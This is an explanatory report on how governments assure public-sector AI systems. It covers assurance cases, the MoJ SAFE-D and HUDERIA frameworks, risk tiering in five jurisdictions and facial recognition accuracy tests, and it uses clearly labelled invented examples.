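The worked example is an imaginary robo-taxi service. More convenience for passengers cannot make up for a risk of injury to pedestrians who get nothing in return. The operator has to give pedestrians some benefit, such as safer streets, or change the service. Taxi drivers who might lose their jobs need compensation, perhaps through retraining. If the team cannot remove an unacceptable combination, the working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system.

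When a team applies these steps to the prison tool, the result depends on how it groups the prisoners, and the template has no rule for doing so. If all prisoners count as one group, they bear some risk of a wrong estimate but also benefit from a less violent prison. If prisoners with wrongly high estimates count as a separate group, they live under suspicion and may get very little in return. Prisoners also cannot opt out. When individuals cannot consent, Porter and colleagues think it acceptable for a trusted regulator to consent for them, but that is a much weaker safeguard for someone in a cell than for a pedestrian.

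Critics such as Luke Munn call AI ethics principles meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. Porter and colleagues reply that their template defines its terms, connects them to engineering work and includes trade-offs in the argument. The charge of toothlessness is harder to answer, because enforcement depends on regulators adopting something like the template. Porter and colleagues also concede that researchers have no settled way to measure psychological harm, loss of privacy or constraints on autonomy. As of 2022, Porter and colleagues had not yet tried the template on a real system.

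### The Ministry of Justice's ethics framework

The Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for prisons, probation and courts in England and Wales, began work on its own framework in 2018, when Turing researchers started interviewing its staff. Their work produced two sets of ideas. One set, the SUM values (short for "support, underwrite and motivate"), is meant to help people decide whether a project is worth doing at all. The values are respect for individual dignity, open and sincere connection with others, care for everyone's wellbeing, and protection of justice and the public interest. SecureSustain's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* describes them as combining medical ethics and human rights.

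The SAFE-D principles are more practical, and the Ministry of Justice's June 2025 framework centres on them. The ministry's *SAFE-D Principles (text only)* (2025) breaks each principle into "core attributes", which serve the same purpose as the property claims in a TEA case. The last column gives examples of questions a team might ask about the prison tool.

| Principle | Some core attributes | Example question |
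|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Safety, security, robustness, accuracy | Will the estimates still be accurate in three years? |
| Accountability | Traceability, answerability, auditability | Which official answers for a wrong estimate? |
| Fairness | Bias mitigation, diversity and inclusivity, non-discrimination, equality | Do the estimates overstate the risk from any ethnic group? |
| Explainability | Interpretability, plain explanations, user training | Can an officer tell a prisoner why his estimate went up? |
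| Data responsibility | Data quality, reliable sources, recency | Who decided what counted as a violent incident? |

Teams identify the principles that apply, weigh their importance, use the attributes to specify what they mean for the project, revise the result with the people affected and then act on it. The Ministry of Justice's *Introduction to the MOJ AI and Data Science Ethics Framework (text only)* (2025) sets out activities for three phases:

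- **Design.** The team holds a workshop to identify the relevant principles, completes a "litmus test" and plans how to involve the people affected.
- **Development.** A second workshop and a questionnaire prompt the team to reflect on its choices while it builds and tests the model, and it returns to the plan for involving people.
- **Deployment.** The team holds an assurance workshop, completes another questionnaire and updates the plan again.

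The project team completes all of this itself, with help from the ministry's data ethics staff if it asks, so the framework is first-party assurance. It runs alongside legal checks, such as data protection impact assessments, and does not replace them. When the ministry tried it on the real violence estimator, the lead data scientist said the process had helped the team assure its partners and plan its monitoring. The Ministry of Justice did not say in its announcement whether the team found a problem or changed the tool.

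### A fairness branch for the prison tool

The four attributes of fairness in SAFE-D can organise a new branch of the imaginary prison case. The claim is that using the estimates to choose prisoners for violence-reduction support does not disadvantage anyone because of their ethnic group. As before, the requirements and results are invented. The test covers the same 1,500 prisoners with the highest estimates, 1,050 from group A and 450 from group B.

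| Attribute | Sub-claim | Evidence (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | The estimates match recorded incidents about equally well for both groups | In each group the average estimate was 1.7 and the average number of recorded incidents was 1.6 |
| Equality | Staff consider both groups for support equally often | Staff considered 94% of group A and 93% of group B within a month |
| Diversity and inclusivity | Prisoners commented on the design and the team answered them | Notes of four meetings, with a reply to each of 23 objections |
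| Bias mitigation | Staff record violent incidents equally often for both groups | An audit of CCTV footage |

The first three sub-claims pass. For the audit, reviewers who do not know anyone's estimate watch footage from shared areas until they have found 100 violent incidents for each group of prisoners. Staff had recorded 60 of group A's incidents and 90 of group B's, because officers were watching group B more closely.

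The audit rebuts the fourth sub-claim and undercuts the evidence for the first. The number of recorded incidents depends on both how violent people are and how closely staff watch them. If the same shares hold across the prison, the 1.6 recorded incidents in group A correspond to about 2.7 actual incidents (1.6 ÷ 0.6), and the 1.6 in group B to about 1.8 (1.6 ÷ 0.9). A prisoner from group B is therefore involved in about a third fewer incidents than a prisoner from group A with the same estimate. The test could not reveal this difference, as with the prison that recorded too few assaults.

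The error can also grow, because officers may watch someone more closely when his estimate is high, record more of what he does and so raise his next estimate. Leaving ethnicity out of the model would not prevent this, because the recorded incidents already reflect the extra attention. The Ministry of Justice guidance warns that biased human decisions in training data will carry over into a system's outputs.

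The simplest correction would be to multiply every group A estimate by 1.5. That would make the estimates more accurate, but it would treat individuals differently because of their race. This would probably be direct discrimination, which the Equality Act does not generally let a public body justify by its good results. A better option is to retrain the model on outcomes that depend less on who is watching, such as injuries treated by prison healthcare. Even then, someone has to decide who caused each injury, and the data would leave out incidents that injure nobody. Until the team has tested the new model, it can claim only that the estimates match the records equally well for both groups, not that they are fair.

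### From HUDERAF to HUDERIA

The Turing Institute also tried to put an assurance case into international guidance. The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, was preparing a treaty on AI and wanted a method for assessing systems. In September 2021 the institute submitted a proposal called *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (HUDERAF; Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021). It had four parts: a preliminary risk analysis, a process for involving affected people, an impact assessment, and an assurance case for the claim that the project had met its goals.

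The Council's AI committee adopted a different version, called HUDERIA, in November 2024. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes its four elements:

1. **Context-based risk analysis (COBRA).** Users look for risk factors in the system's purpose, design and deployment, and list the rights it could affect. They also ask "zero questions", for example whether an existing process would solve the problem better than AI.
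2. **Stakeholder engagement.** Users identify who could be harmed and decide how to involve them. They also consider how their own backgrounds may limit what they notice.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** Users examine how each harm could happen and how serious it would be.
4. **Mitigation plan.** Users try first to avoid each harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position, and turn to compensation last.

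The list no longer includes an assurance case. A prison service following HUDERIA would write down that the records are biased and plan to retrain the model. It should also monitor the results, but nobody has to argue that retraining solved the problem. The service could still add an assurance case, because users may adapt the method or combine it with others. They may also ignore it, because HUDERIA is not legally binding, even on countries that join the treaty.

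Users rate each potential harm on four variables. Scale is how serious the harm would be, including for people who would suffer it more acutely than others. Scope is how many people it would affect and for how long. Reversibility is how far, and with how much effort, those people could return to their earlier position. For example, a wrongly high estimate may be easy to correct, but a prisoner moved away from his family partly because of it cannot get back the visits he missed. Scale, scope and reversibility together make up the harm's severity. The fourth variable, probability, is how likely the harm is.

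HUDERAF also included a "Risk Index Number". The adopted version lets users choose between a number, a matrix, a set of rules and a purely qualitative judgement. The choice matters because a number can rank a minor harm to many people above a grave harm to one. Suppose a prison service rates scale, scope and probability from 1 to 4 and adds the ratings. Wrongly holding one man in solitary confinement for weeks might score 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, while delaying a routine appointment by a day for thousands of prisoners might score 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. HUDERIA advises users who combine the variables to take account of grave harms to a few people as well as lesser harms to many.

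*From Treaty to Practice*, by Leslie and Klymchuk, describes a pilot that Ukraine's digital ministry ran in 2024 and 2025. Companies, each with a legally trained mentor, applied HUDERIA to products that included a video analytics platform, a tool for filling in doctors' reports and a computer-vision fitness app. Participants asked for basic training in human rights and for more examples of how severe a harm would be for different groups, which suggests that two teams could rate the same harm quite differently. Leslie helped develop HUDERIA and Klymchuk advises the Ukrainian government. Their account is positive but gives no example of a product that changed. In August 2025 the ministry added the method to its AI "sandbox", where developers test products with official guidance.

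### Are rights limits, or risks to be traded?

All these methods borrow from risk management, where a large enough benefit can justify a small enough risk. Many philosophers and lawyers think rights work differently. Robert Nozick called them "side constraints" because they restrict what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good the goal. A prison policy that discriminates against 50 men and prevents 60 assaults may do more good than harm, but it still wrongs the 50 men. The ethics frameworks can encourage this kind of trade-off. The Ministry of Justice states that its SAFE-D principles "are not absolute", and an early step in HUDERIA is to ask whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks.

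One reply is that the law itself weighs some rights. The European Convention allows no exceptions to the ban on torture and on inhuman or degrading treatment. But it does allow a state to interfere with private life if the interference is lawful, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. In the *Bank Mellat* case of 2013, the UK Supreme Court divided proportionality into four questions, and each could become a sub-claim in the prison case:

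- **Is the aim important enough?** Preventing violence clearly is.
- **Does the measure help to achieve it?** The safety branch supplies part of the evidence, because the tool found more of the violent prisoners than counting by hand did. The team would also need evidence that the support reduces violence.
- **Could something less intrusive do the job?** The team could test a model that uses less personal data.
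- **Is the benefit worth the intrusion?** Measurements can inform this answer, but somebody has to make the judgement.

The objection is therefore right about inhuman treatment and direct race discrimination, but too strong for privacy.

The methods also set some limits on trade-offs. In PRAISE, the team has to remove unacceptable combinations before balancing the rest. Users of HUDERIA are meant to consider whether a system is incompatible with human rights, as well as whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The Ministry of Justice separates its principles from rules, such as legal requirements, which "place harder limits on choice and action". A team can build such limits into an assurance case by giving each right its own sub-claim and requiring all of them to hold. If the claim about discrimination fails, the top claim then fails too, however much violence the tool prevents, whereas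 an additive score could let that benefit offset the discrimination.

Rights belong to individuals, so a low error rate is not enough to show that a system respects them. Even if only 2% of estimates about prisoners are badly wrong, each prisoner in that 2% still has a right to fair treatment, which depends partly on whether he can see the estimate, challenge it and get it corrected. A team can test whether the procedure allows this. It could put 50 false entries into a copy of the records, have volunteers challenge them through the normal complaints process, and count how many entries staff correct within a week.

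### Who judges the argument?

Under PRAISE, a system can be acceptable even if some people object, as long as their objections are unreasonable. Someone has to decide which objections are reasonable, and a prison service that wants to use its new tool has an interest in finding them unreasonable. Porter and colleagues warn that the discussion could become "a forum to prioritise dominant interests". They want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on what everyone affected could accept. Even so, prisoners may hesitate to criticise a tool in front of the staff who control their daily lives.

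The official frameworks leave more of the judging to the organisation itself. The Ministry of Justice's project teams assess their own work. Users of HUDERIA decide whether and how to involve affected people. A newer framework for the whole of government also relies on self-assessment, and Data in government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025) announced a tool for this.

Burr and colleagues suggest publishing the assurance case. They accept that it normally presents only one side, like a barrister's argument, and think that open criticism can supply the other. Privacy, commercial secrecy and the risk that people will game the system limit how much an organisation can publish. A prison could not release individual records, for example, but it could publish its claims, its test results by ethnic group and the doubts it decided to accept.

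A court makes the final decision on whether a public body has broken the law, and an assurance case does not bind it. A published assurance case could still help the person bringing the claim. The subpostmasters had to challenge Horizon without the records of its faults. A prisoner who could read the fairness branch of the assurance case would know which groups the team had tested, what the CCTV audit had found and which doubts officials had accepted.

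## How do governments decide how much assurance a system needs?

Most AI tools in a benefits office could do little harm, so few justify a full assurance case. Governments therefore sort systems into risk tiers, which determine how much assurance each system needs. Suppose an office has 40 AI systems and 600 working days a year to assure them. An even split gives each system 15 days, which is more than a spam filter needs but not enough for a tool that can stop someone's payments. With tiers, the office could spend 3 days on each of 30 low-risk systems, 30 days on each of 8 medium-risk systems and 135 days on each of the 2 that could do serious harm.

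A tiering scheme needs a rule for sorting systems and a fixed set of duties for each tier. Fixed duties make it harder for a team with a deadline to negotiate its way out of a check. The EDPS (2026), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, also matches human oversight to risk. It says processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk needs more formal and robust oversight, while lighter checks may be enough for other processing.

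It is harder to notice that a system's tier is too low than that it is too high, because nobody carries out the checks that might have exposed the mistake. When the tier is too high, the system's team has extra work and a reason to complain.

### Canada's points system

Canada sorts systems by adding up points. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses an automated decision system. (The Treasury Board is the committee of ministers that oversees federal spending and administration.) The rule covers administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

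A tool can fall under the directive even if an official makes the final decision. The secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes software that sorts applications by machine-generated criteria or gives an officer a score for an applicant. It excludes software that only applies a fixed legal rule, such as a minimum age. Some institutions are also exempt, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects tax and pays family benefits.

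The rest of this section uses an invented example, a tool that scores new disability benefit claims for complexity. Simple claims go to a fast queue and get an answer in about a week. Complex ones go to a specialist team and take about two months. An officer decides every claim.

The maximum scores below come from the secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as it stood in May 2026. The last column is invented.

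| Risk area | What the questions cover | Maximum | Triage tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, the people served, legal authority | 22 | 12 |
| System | Who built it, what it can do, who is accountable | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | Whether anyone can explain it, whether it keeps learning | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income; whether they can be reversed | 52 | 30 |
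| Data | Personal information, sources, bias, security | 55 | 32 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **169** | **92** |

The invented team's raw score is 92 out of 169, or 54.4%. The team also answers 41 questions about consultation and safeguards, worth up to 77 points. If it earns at least 80% of those points (62 or more), the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The team earns 64, so its score falls to 92 × 0.85 = 78.2, or 46.3% of the maximum.

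That moves the system from Level III to Level II. The table gives the main duties in the 2023 text of the directive.

| Level | Score | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | Publish a general explanation of common decisions. No expert review, and the system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | Get an expert review and publish the findings or a summary; tell clients about the automation. The system may still decide without direct human involvement |
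| III: high | 51–75% | Expert review and notice; a person makes the final decision; staff complete training; the deputy head, the department's top official, approves the system |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | Review by at least two experts; a person makes the final decision; staff repeat their training and the department checks that they have done it; the Treasury Board approves the system |

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The type of expert review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

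For the triage tool, the deduction removes the requirements that a person make each final decision and that the deputy head approve the system. The agency still plans to keep officers in charge. For a riskier system with a raw score of 78%, the deduction would lower the score to 66.3%, moving the system from Level IV to Level III. The department's top official could then approve it without needing ministers' approval.

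The deduction is all or nothing. With 61 mitigation points the triage tool stays at Level III, and with 62 it drops to Level II, so one answer about paperwork can determine whether a person must make the decision. The deduction can bring a system down from Level IV only if its raw score is no higher than about 88%. Once the level is set, carrying out the duties attached to it does not lower it further.

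### Australia: judgement within a national framework

The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), agreed with the states and territories, asks governments to assess uses of AI case by case, doing the most work in high-risk settings and keeping paperwork light elsewhere. It suggests they consider review bodies or risk committees for high-risk uses. The framework has no points system or numbered tiers, and each government writes its own detailed rules.

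The second version of the Australian federal government's policy on responsible AI use took effect in December 2025 and phases in compulsory impact assessments for uses that meet its criteria. Teams rate how severe and how likely each harm is, then combine the two into a low, medium or high rating. New South Wales has required a self-assessment since 2022 and can send high-risk projects to an expert review committee. Canada's directive had already required impact assessments for automated decisions, including those made with AI, from April 2020, although Australia's national framework calls New South Wales the first government in the world to mandate an AI assurance framework.

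This approach can account for circumstances that a questionnaire's writers did not foresee, but the rating depends heavily on who does it. One team might treat a two-month wait for disability benefit as an inconvenience, while another might ask how the claimant will pay the rent.

### The United States: one threshold

The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, uses a single threshold. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, classes AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must then test the system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor results, train the operators, make sure people can intervene, offer a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place.

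The memorandum also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including decisions about access to federal benefits. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing if the particular use does not meet the definition. Its chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements, for example if meeting one would increase the overall risk.

### The EU: a list of uses, and a rights assessment

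The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for a list of high-risk uses, requires openness about some others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest largely unregulated. The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, some tools for assessing the risk of reoffending, and systems that help judges research and apply the law.

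A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things about people, such as their health or finances.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. For a benefits tool, the provider does this itself by checking its quality management and technical documents against the Act. Outside bodies are involved mainly in assessing some biometric systems.

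A public body that uses a high-risk system usually has to carry out a separate fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. It must describe:

- how it will use the system, and in which process
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms those people could suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

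For the triage tool, the agency would have to write down that wrongly scoring a case as complex could leave a disabled person without money for two months. It would also have to explain how that person could complain, and send the results to the national regulator. But the Act sets no level of risk at which the agency must give up the project, and it does not require the regulator to approve the assessment before the tool is used. The assessment resembles HUDERIA, but is compulsory under EU law.

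The Act originally applied these high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, so an agency should check the amended text before relying on the 2026 date. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for systems already on the market before the rules began to apply.

### The UK: tiers R1 to R4

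The UK has a detailed tiering model, but it is unclear whether public bodies must follow it. *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), from the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), sorts systems into R1 (low), R2 (medium), R3 (high) and R4 (critical). The government merged CDDO into its Government Digital Service in 2025. The paper describes the model's minimum commitments as mandatory for every AI service in the public sector, but it also calls the model a "reference release", and no Act of Parliament sets these tiers.

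It also contradicts itself. One part requires a public entry in the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's register of such tools, from R2 upwards, while another requires it only from R3. Quarterly re-certification applies to R4 in one place and to both R3 and R4 in another. Until ministers or the Government Digital Service decide the document's official status, departments would do better to treat it as detailed guidance than as binding rules.

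Unlike the other four designs, the UK model sets numerical minimums for performance. An R3 system should be right at least 92% of the time, with a gap of no more than 5 percentage points between protected groups. For R4, the figures are 95% and 3 points. Fixed minimums give teams a clear target, but accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is much more common than the other. If only 5% of disability claims are complex, a tool that labels every claim as simple is 95% accurate. It meets the accuracy minimum for both tiers but identifies none of the complex claims.

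### One tool under five sets of rules

The table applies each design to the invented triage tool, as if the agency belonged to the government in question.

| Rules | Likely tier | What the result depends on | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Level II, or III without the deduction | Points for risk and for safeguards | At least one expert, with published findings |
| Australia | Medium or high | How seriously the team takes a delayed payment | Senior officials; in New South Wales, possibly a review committee |
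| United States | High-impact, or below the threshold | Whether the score is a principal basis for the decision | A reviewer inside the agency |
| EU | High-risk, or off the list | Whether sorting claims is part of evaluating eligibility | The provider checks the system; the regulator receives the agency's rights assessment |
| UK | R3, possibly R4 | Whether the claimants count as vulnerable | The department's assurance board; an external auditor at R4 |

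The main disagreement is over how to classify triage. Under Canada's scope guide, a score that assists an officer is enough to bring a system under the rules. In the US and the EU, an agency could argue that the tool only determines how soon an officer reads a claim, and that the officer decides whether to pay. If that argument succeeded, most of the special duties would not apply. The UK model lists benefits triage as an R3 use, but it puts vulnerable groups and statutory functions in R4, and disability benefit involves both.

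A higher tier does not always bring more outside scrutiny. Canada puts the tool in its second-lowest level but still requires a published expert review. The EU may class the same tool as high-risk yet let the provider assess it. Anyone comparing countries should therefore look at the duties each tier imposes rather than its name.

### When teams score themselves

All five designs leave the first classification to the organisation that wants to use the system, or to its supplier. A Canadian example shows how much this matters. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that triages recalculations of employment insurance. The department receives about 300,000 requests for recalculation each year, because new information about a claim can change how much someone should receive. The model predicts whether the benefit would rise, fall or stay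 the same, so that the department can close older cases in which nothing would change.

The department gave the model 30 raw points and rated it Level I, which meant no expert review and no notice to claimants. If the maximum was 126 points, as in an earlier version of the secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the score was 23.8%. Three more points would have raised the model to Level II.

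Several of the answers look generous. The department said that people claiming employment insurance were not particularly vulnerable. It expected little or no effect on their economic interests, although the worst case it described was the model marking a claim "no change" when the claim deserved a higher benefit. It said the model was 90% accurate at identifying unchanged claims. If that means 90% of the claims marked "no change" are unchanged, closing 100,000 of them would include 10,000 mistakes, some of which would cost claimants money. The department did plan random manual checks, and officers would recalculate any claim that a claimant asked about.

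The written reasons are also thin. The department answered six questions with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog. Three of those questions asked why the project's effects would be brief, why it would have little effect on people's rights, and why it would have little effect on equality and privacy. This doesn't prove bad faith, because a busy team that believes in its project could sincerely fill in the form this way.

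The scoring rules can also lower a system's rating. Canada tells teams that do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score, so a team that has not investigated a risk can get a lower score than one that has. Teams also earn many of the mitigation points for having a process. The employment insurance model, for example, earned two points for having a documented way to test data for bias, whatever the tests found.

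Adding points across areas creates another problem. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision, and nothing elsewhere, would have 60 of 169 points, or 35.5%, which is only Level II. A real system that dangerous would almost certainly score points for its data and algorithm too, but it would need 27 of them to reach Level III. A simple fix would be to put any system with an answer of "very high impact" on people's rights, health or income in at least Level III, whatever its total.

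### What defenders say

Supporters of the Canadian system can point out that the questions have improved. The secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) replaced the question about vulnerable clients with one about whether the service deals with "equity denied groups". Teams now rate the effects a decision "could have" instead of what those effects "will likely be". They also have to say how serious it would be if the system wrongly overlooked someone, an error the employment insurance model could make.

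Benoit Deshaies, who helped to run the process at the Treasury Board, said in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) that the quality of assessments had risen over five years. He said IT departments often completed the early ones on their own, whereas later teams were more likely to include lawyers and specialists in the service. Deshaies was describing his own programme, and departments do not have to work with his team, so this is weak evidence of how good a typical assessment is.

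Publication is a stronger defence. The weaknesses in the employment insurance assessment are visible because the department had to publish its answers. Kaye also interviewed William Tao, an immigration lawyer and critic of the process. The immigration department's assessments are his main public source on its automated systems. A document published with one of them showed that travel history and country of origin affected how a tool sorted applicants, which gives lawyers something specific to challenge.

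Expert review is meant to catch poor answers before a system goes live. Under the secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, projects at Levels II, III and IV need it. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the secretariat's November draft of the amendments, proposed that reviewers examine the impact assessment as well as the system. That would help with a system wrongly placed at Level II, but not with one wrongly placed at Level I, because Level I systems have no reviewer. The secretariat could close this gap cheaply by having outsiders rescore a random sample of Level I assessments each year.

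Letting teams make the first assessment also has practical advantages. They know the system best, and sending every spam filter to an outside assessor would use up the time that tiers are supposed to save.

### How staff use the tool

Even an honest score reflects only the planned use, and staff may use the system differently. The triage tool is meant to affect only the queue. But officers on the specialist team know that the software has classified every claim they see as complex, and they may start to read "complex" as "suspicious". The tool would then also influence who gets paid.

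The agency can test whether the choice of queue affects decisions. Suppose it takes 800 claims with high complexity scores and sends half of them, at random, to ordinary officers who cannot see the score. The specialist team refuses 31% of its 400 claims and the ordinary officers refuse 22% of theirs. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 9 percentage points, since the margin of error is about 6. The agency would still have to find out which group was right, because specialists may be better at spotting claims that fail the rules. Either way, the choice of queue is affecting decisions, so the agency can no longer defend a low tier by saying that the tool only sorts claims.

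Defenders of tiers reply that an agency has to choose a tier before launch, when nobody has seen how staff behave, and that later reviews can correct the choice. Canada requires departments to review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. If only officers' habits change, the scheduled review is the only one that would catch it, and only if someone had collected the evidence. The 2024 draft would have had departments record complaints, unexpected effects and the occasions when staff overrule the system. For the triage tool, the agency could also make the random trial a condition of approval, and agree in advance how large a gap in refusals would move the tool up a tier.

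## What tests show that police facial recognition is accurate and fair enough to use?

A wrong face match can lead to an arrest, so most tiering schemes would put police facial recognition near the top. It is also one of the few public uses of AI in Britain for which an independent laboratory has published error rates by ethnic group. The software measures a face in a photograph and scores how similar it is to other faces. Police use it in three ways:

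- **Retrospective.** After a crime, staff take a face from CCTV, a phone or social media and search for it among images of known people. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, the Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records. An operator checks the results before passing any match to investigators. Police also use these searches to identify missing or dead people, as the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) explains.
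- **Live.** Cameras scan everyone who walks past and compare each face with a watchlist. POST counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using this in March 2026.
- **Officer-initiated.** An officer photographs someone in the street and searches for the face straight away on a mobile device.

A false match in live or officer-initiated use affects the person standing in front of the officer, while one in a retrospective search affects someone in the database, who may not know they have become a possible suspect.

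### The match threshold

The match threshold is the similarity score a face must reach before the software returns it as a candidate. Suppose police search for a burglar whose custody photograph scores 0.86 against the CCTV image, while a stranger who looks like him scores 0.82. With the threshold at 0.8, the software returns both men. At 0.85 it returns only the burglar, and at 0.9 it returns nobody.

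Testers need two measures. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is how often a search returns the right person when that person is in the database. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is how often a search returns someone when the person searched for is not in the database. Raising the threshold, which is the similarity score required for a match, lowers both rates. If a police force publishes only one rate, or leaves out the threshold, the public learns very little about how accurate the system is.

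### The test of the national database's software

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec algorithm that searches the Police National Database. The laboratory, which is the UK's national measurement institute, ran the test for the Home Office. The testers took photographs of 401 volunteers from acting and extras agencies and the police cadets, and mixed these with about 180,000 "filler" images, real custody photographs divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose picture was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose picture was not.

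With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns wrong candidates when the right person is not in the database. At a threshold of 0.9, it produced no false positives and had a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 91.9%. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 raised the TPIR to 99.0% and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) to 2.7%.

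The 2.7% figure combines very different rates for different ethnic groups. At a threshold of 0.8, the FPIR was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The table uses the laboratory's rates to show how many of every 1,000 searches for someone who is not in the database would return at least one wrong person.

| Person searched for | Threshold 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
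|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White woman | 149 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Asian man | 386 | 53 | 4 | 0 |
| Asian woman | 480 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Black man | 268 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Black woman | 716 | 99 | 12 | 0 |

Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the 9.9% rate behind the figure of 99 is imprecise. The laboratory's standard error of 2.6 percentage points implies a range of roughly 5% to 15%. Even the low end of that range is far above the rate for White women.

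How much this matters depends on how many of the people police search for are in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women at a threshold of 0.8, and 100 of the women are in the database. The software should find 99 of them. It would also return a wrong person in about 89 of the other 900 searches, so nearly half of the searches that produced a result would return only wrong people. For 1,000 White people, with 100 again in the database, it would find 99 and return a wrong person less than once. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would lose about nine of the correct results for Black women and remove all 89 wrong ones, if the software made no such errors at that threshold, as in the test.

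The people a search wrongly returns mostly share the sex and ethnicity of the person in the photograph. The laboratory estimated who they would be if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of national arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of the false top candidates, although they account for 1% of arrests. White men account for 69% of arrests and would make up 29% of the false top candidates. The laboratory also found that the choice of whom to search for can affect the mix of false candidates more than the algorithm's bias does. Even an unbiased algorithm would wrongly return more people from one group if police searched for that group more often.

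The test was easier than police work in two ways. The volunteers' faces were in focus and fully in the frame, at a resolution few CCTV cameras achieve. The test database was also about a ninetieth of the size of the real one, and searching more faces makes finding a lookalike more likely. If every stranger had the same small, independent chance of resembling the suspect, an FPIR of 0.04% among 180,000 images would become about 3.6% among 16.5 million. The real increase is probably smaller, because some people have many lookalikes and others have none, but a force shouldn't assume that the laboratory's rates will apply to its own searches.

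### How much does a result of zero prove?

Although the test found no false positives at 0.9 in 3,914 searches, the true rate could still be about 0.08%, or 77 in every 100,000 searches. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent searches is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n (the rule of three), which is about 0.08% for 3,914 searches.

The searches were also not independent, because each volunteer supplied about ten of them and someone with a lookalike in the database could cause several errors. At a threshold of 0.8, the laboratory put the standard error of the overall FPIR at 0.5 percentage points, whereas 3,914 independent searches would have given about 0.26. This suggests the test was about as informative as 1,050 independent searches, which raises the limit to about 0.3%. For Black women, the same calculation gives the equivalent of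 about 130 independent searches and a limit of 2.3%.

These figures are upper limits, and the true rates are probably lower. The rate for Black women fell from 9.9% to 1.2% when the threshold was raised from 0.8 to 0.85, so it is likely to be well under 1% at 0.9. But a force that wants to promise fewer than one false match per 1,000 searches for Black women would need to test hundreds or thousands more volunteers.

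### A perfect score for another algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers software that the Home Office plans to use for its new matching service. The laboratory ran the same searches with the same photographs. Every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no wrong match scored above 3,051, on a different scale from Cognitec's. Any threshold between those numbers gives a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of zero for every group.

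Much of the improvement is real. When the laboratory lowered IDEMIA's threshold until the overall false positive identification rate (FPIR) reached 2%, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women, a gap small enough to be due to chance. At a similar overall rate, Cognitec produced about a hundred times as many false positives for Black women as for White women.

In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* described a new retrospective algorithm, presumably this one, as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". Forces can start using it in 2027. The test supports a narrower claim. The laboratory used the scores of the photographs it was testing to find the range of thresholds that gave perfect results. A stricter test would fix the threshold first and then try it on new faces. Good photographs also raise the scores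 of correct matches. On a blurred CCTV image, the right person might score 2,900, and an operator who lowered the threshold to find him would be back in the range where false matches occur. At a much stricter setting, which missed 5% of correct matches overall, the IDEMIA algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women, a statistically significant difference.

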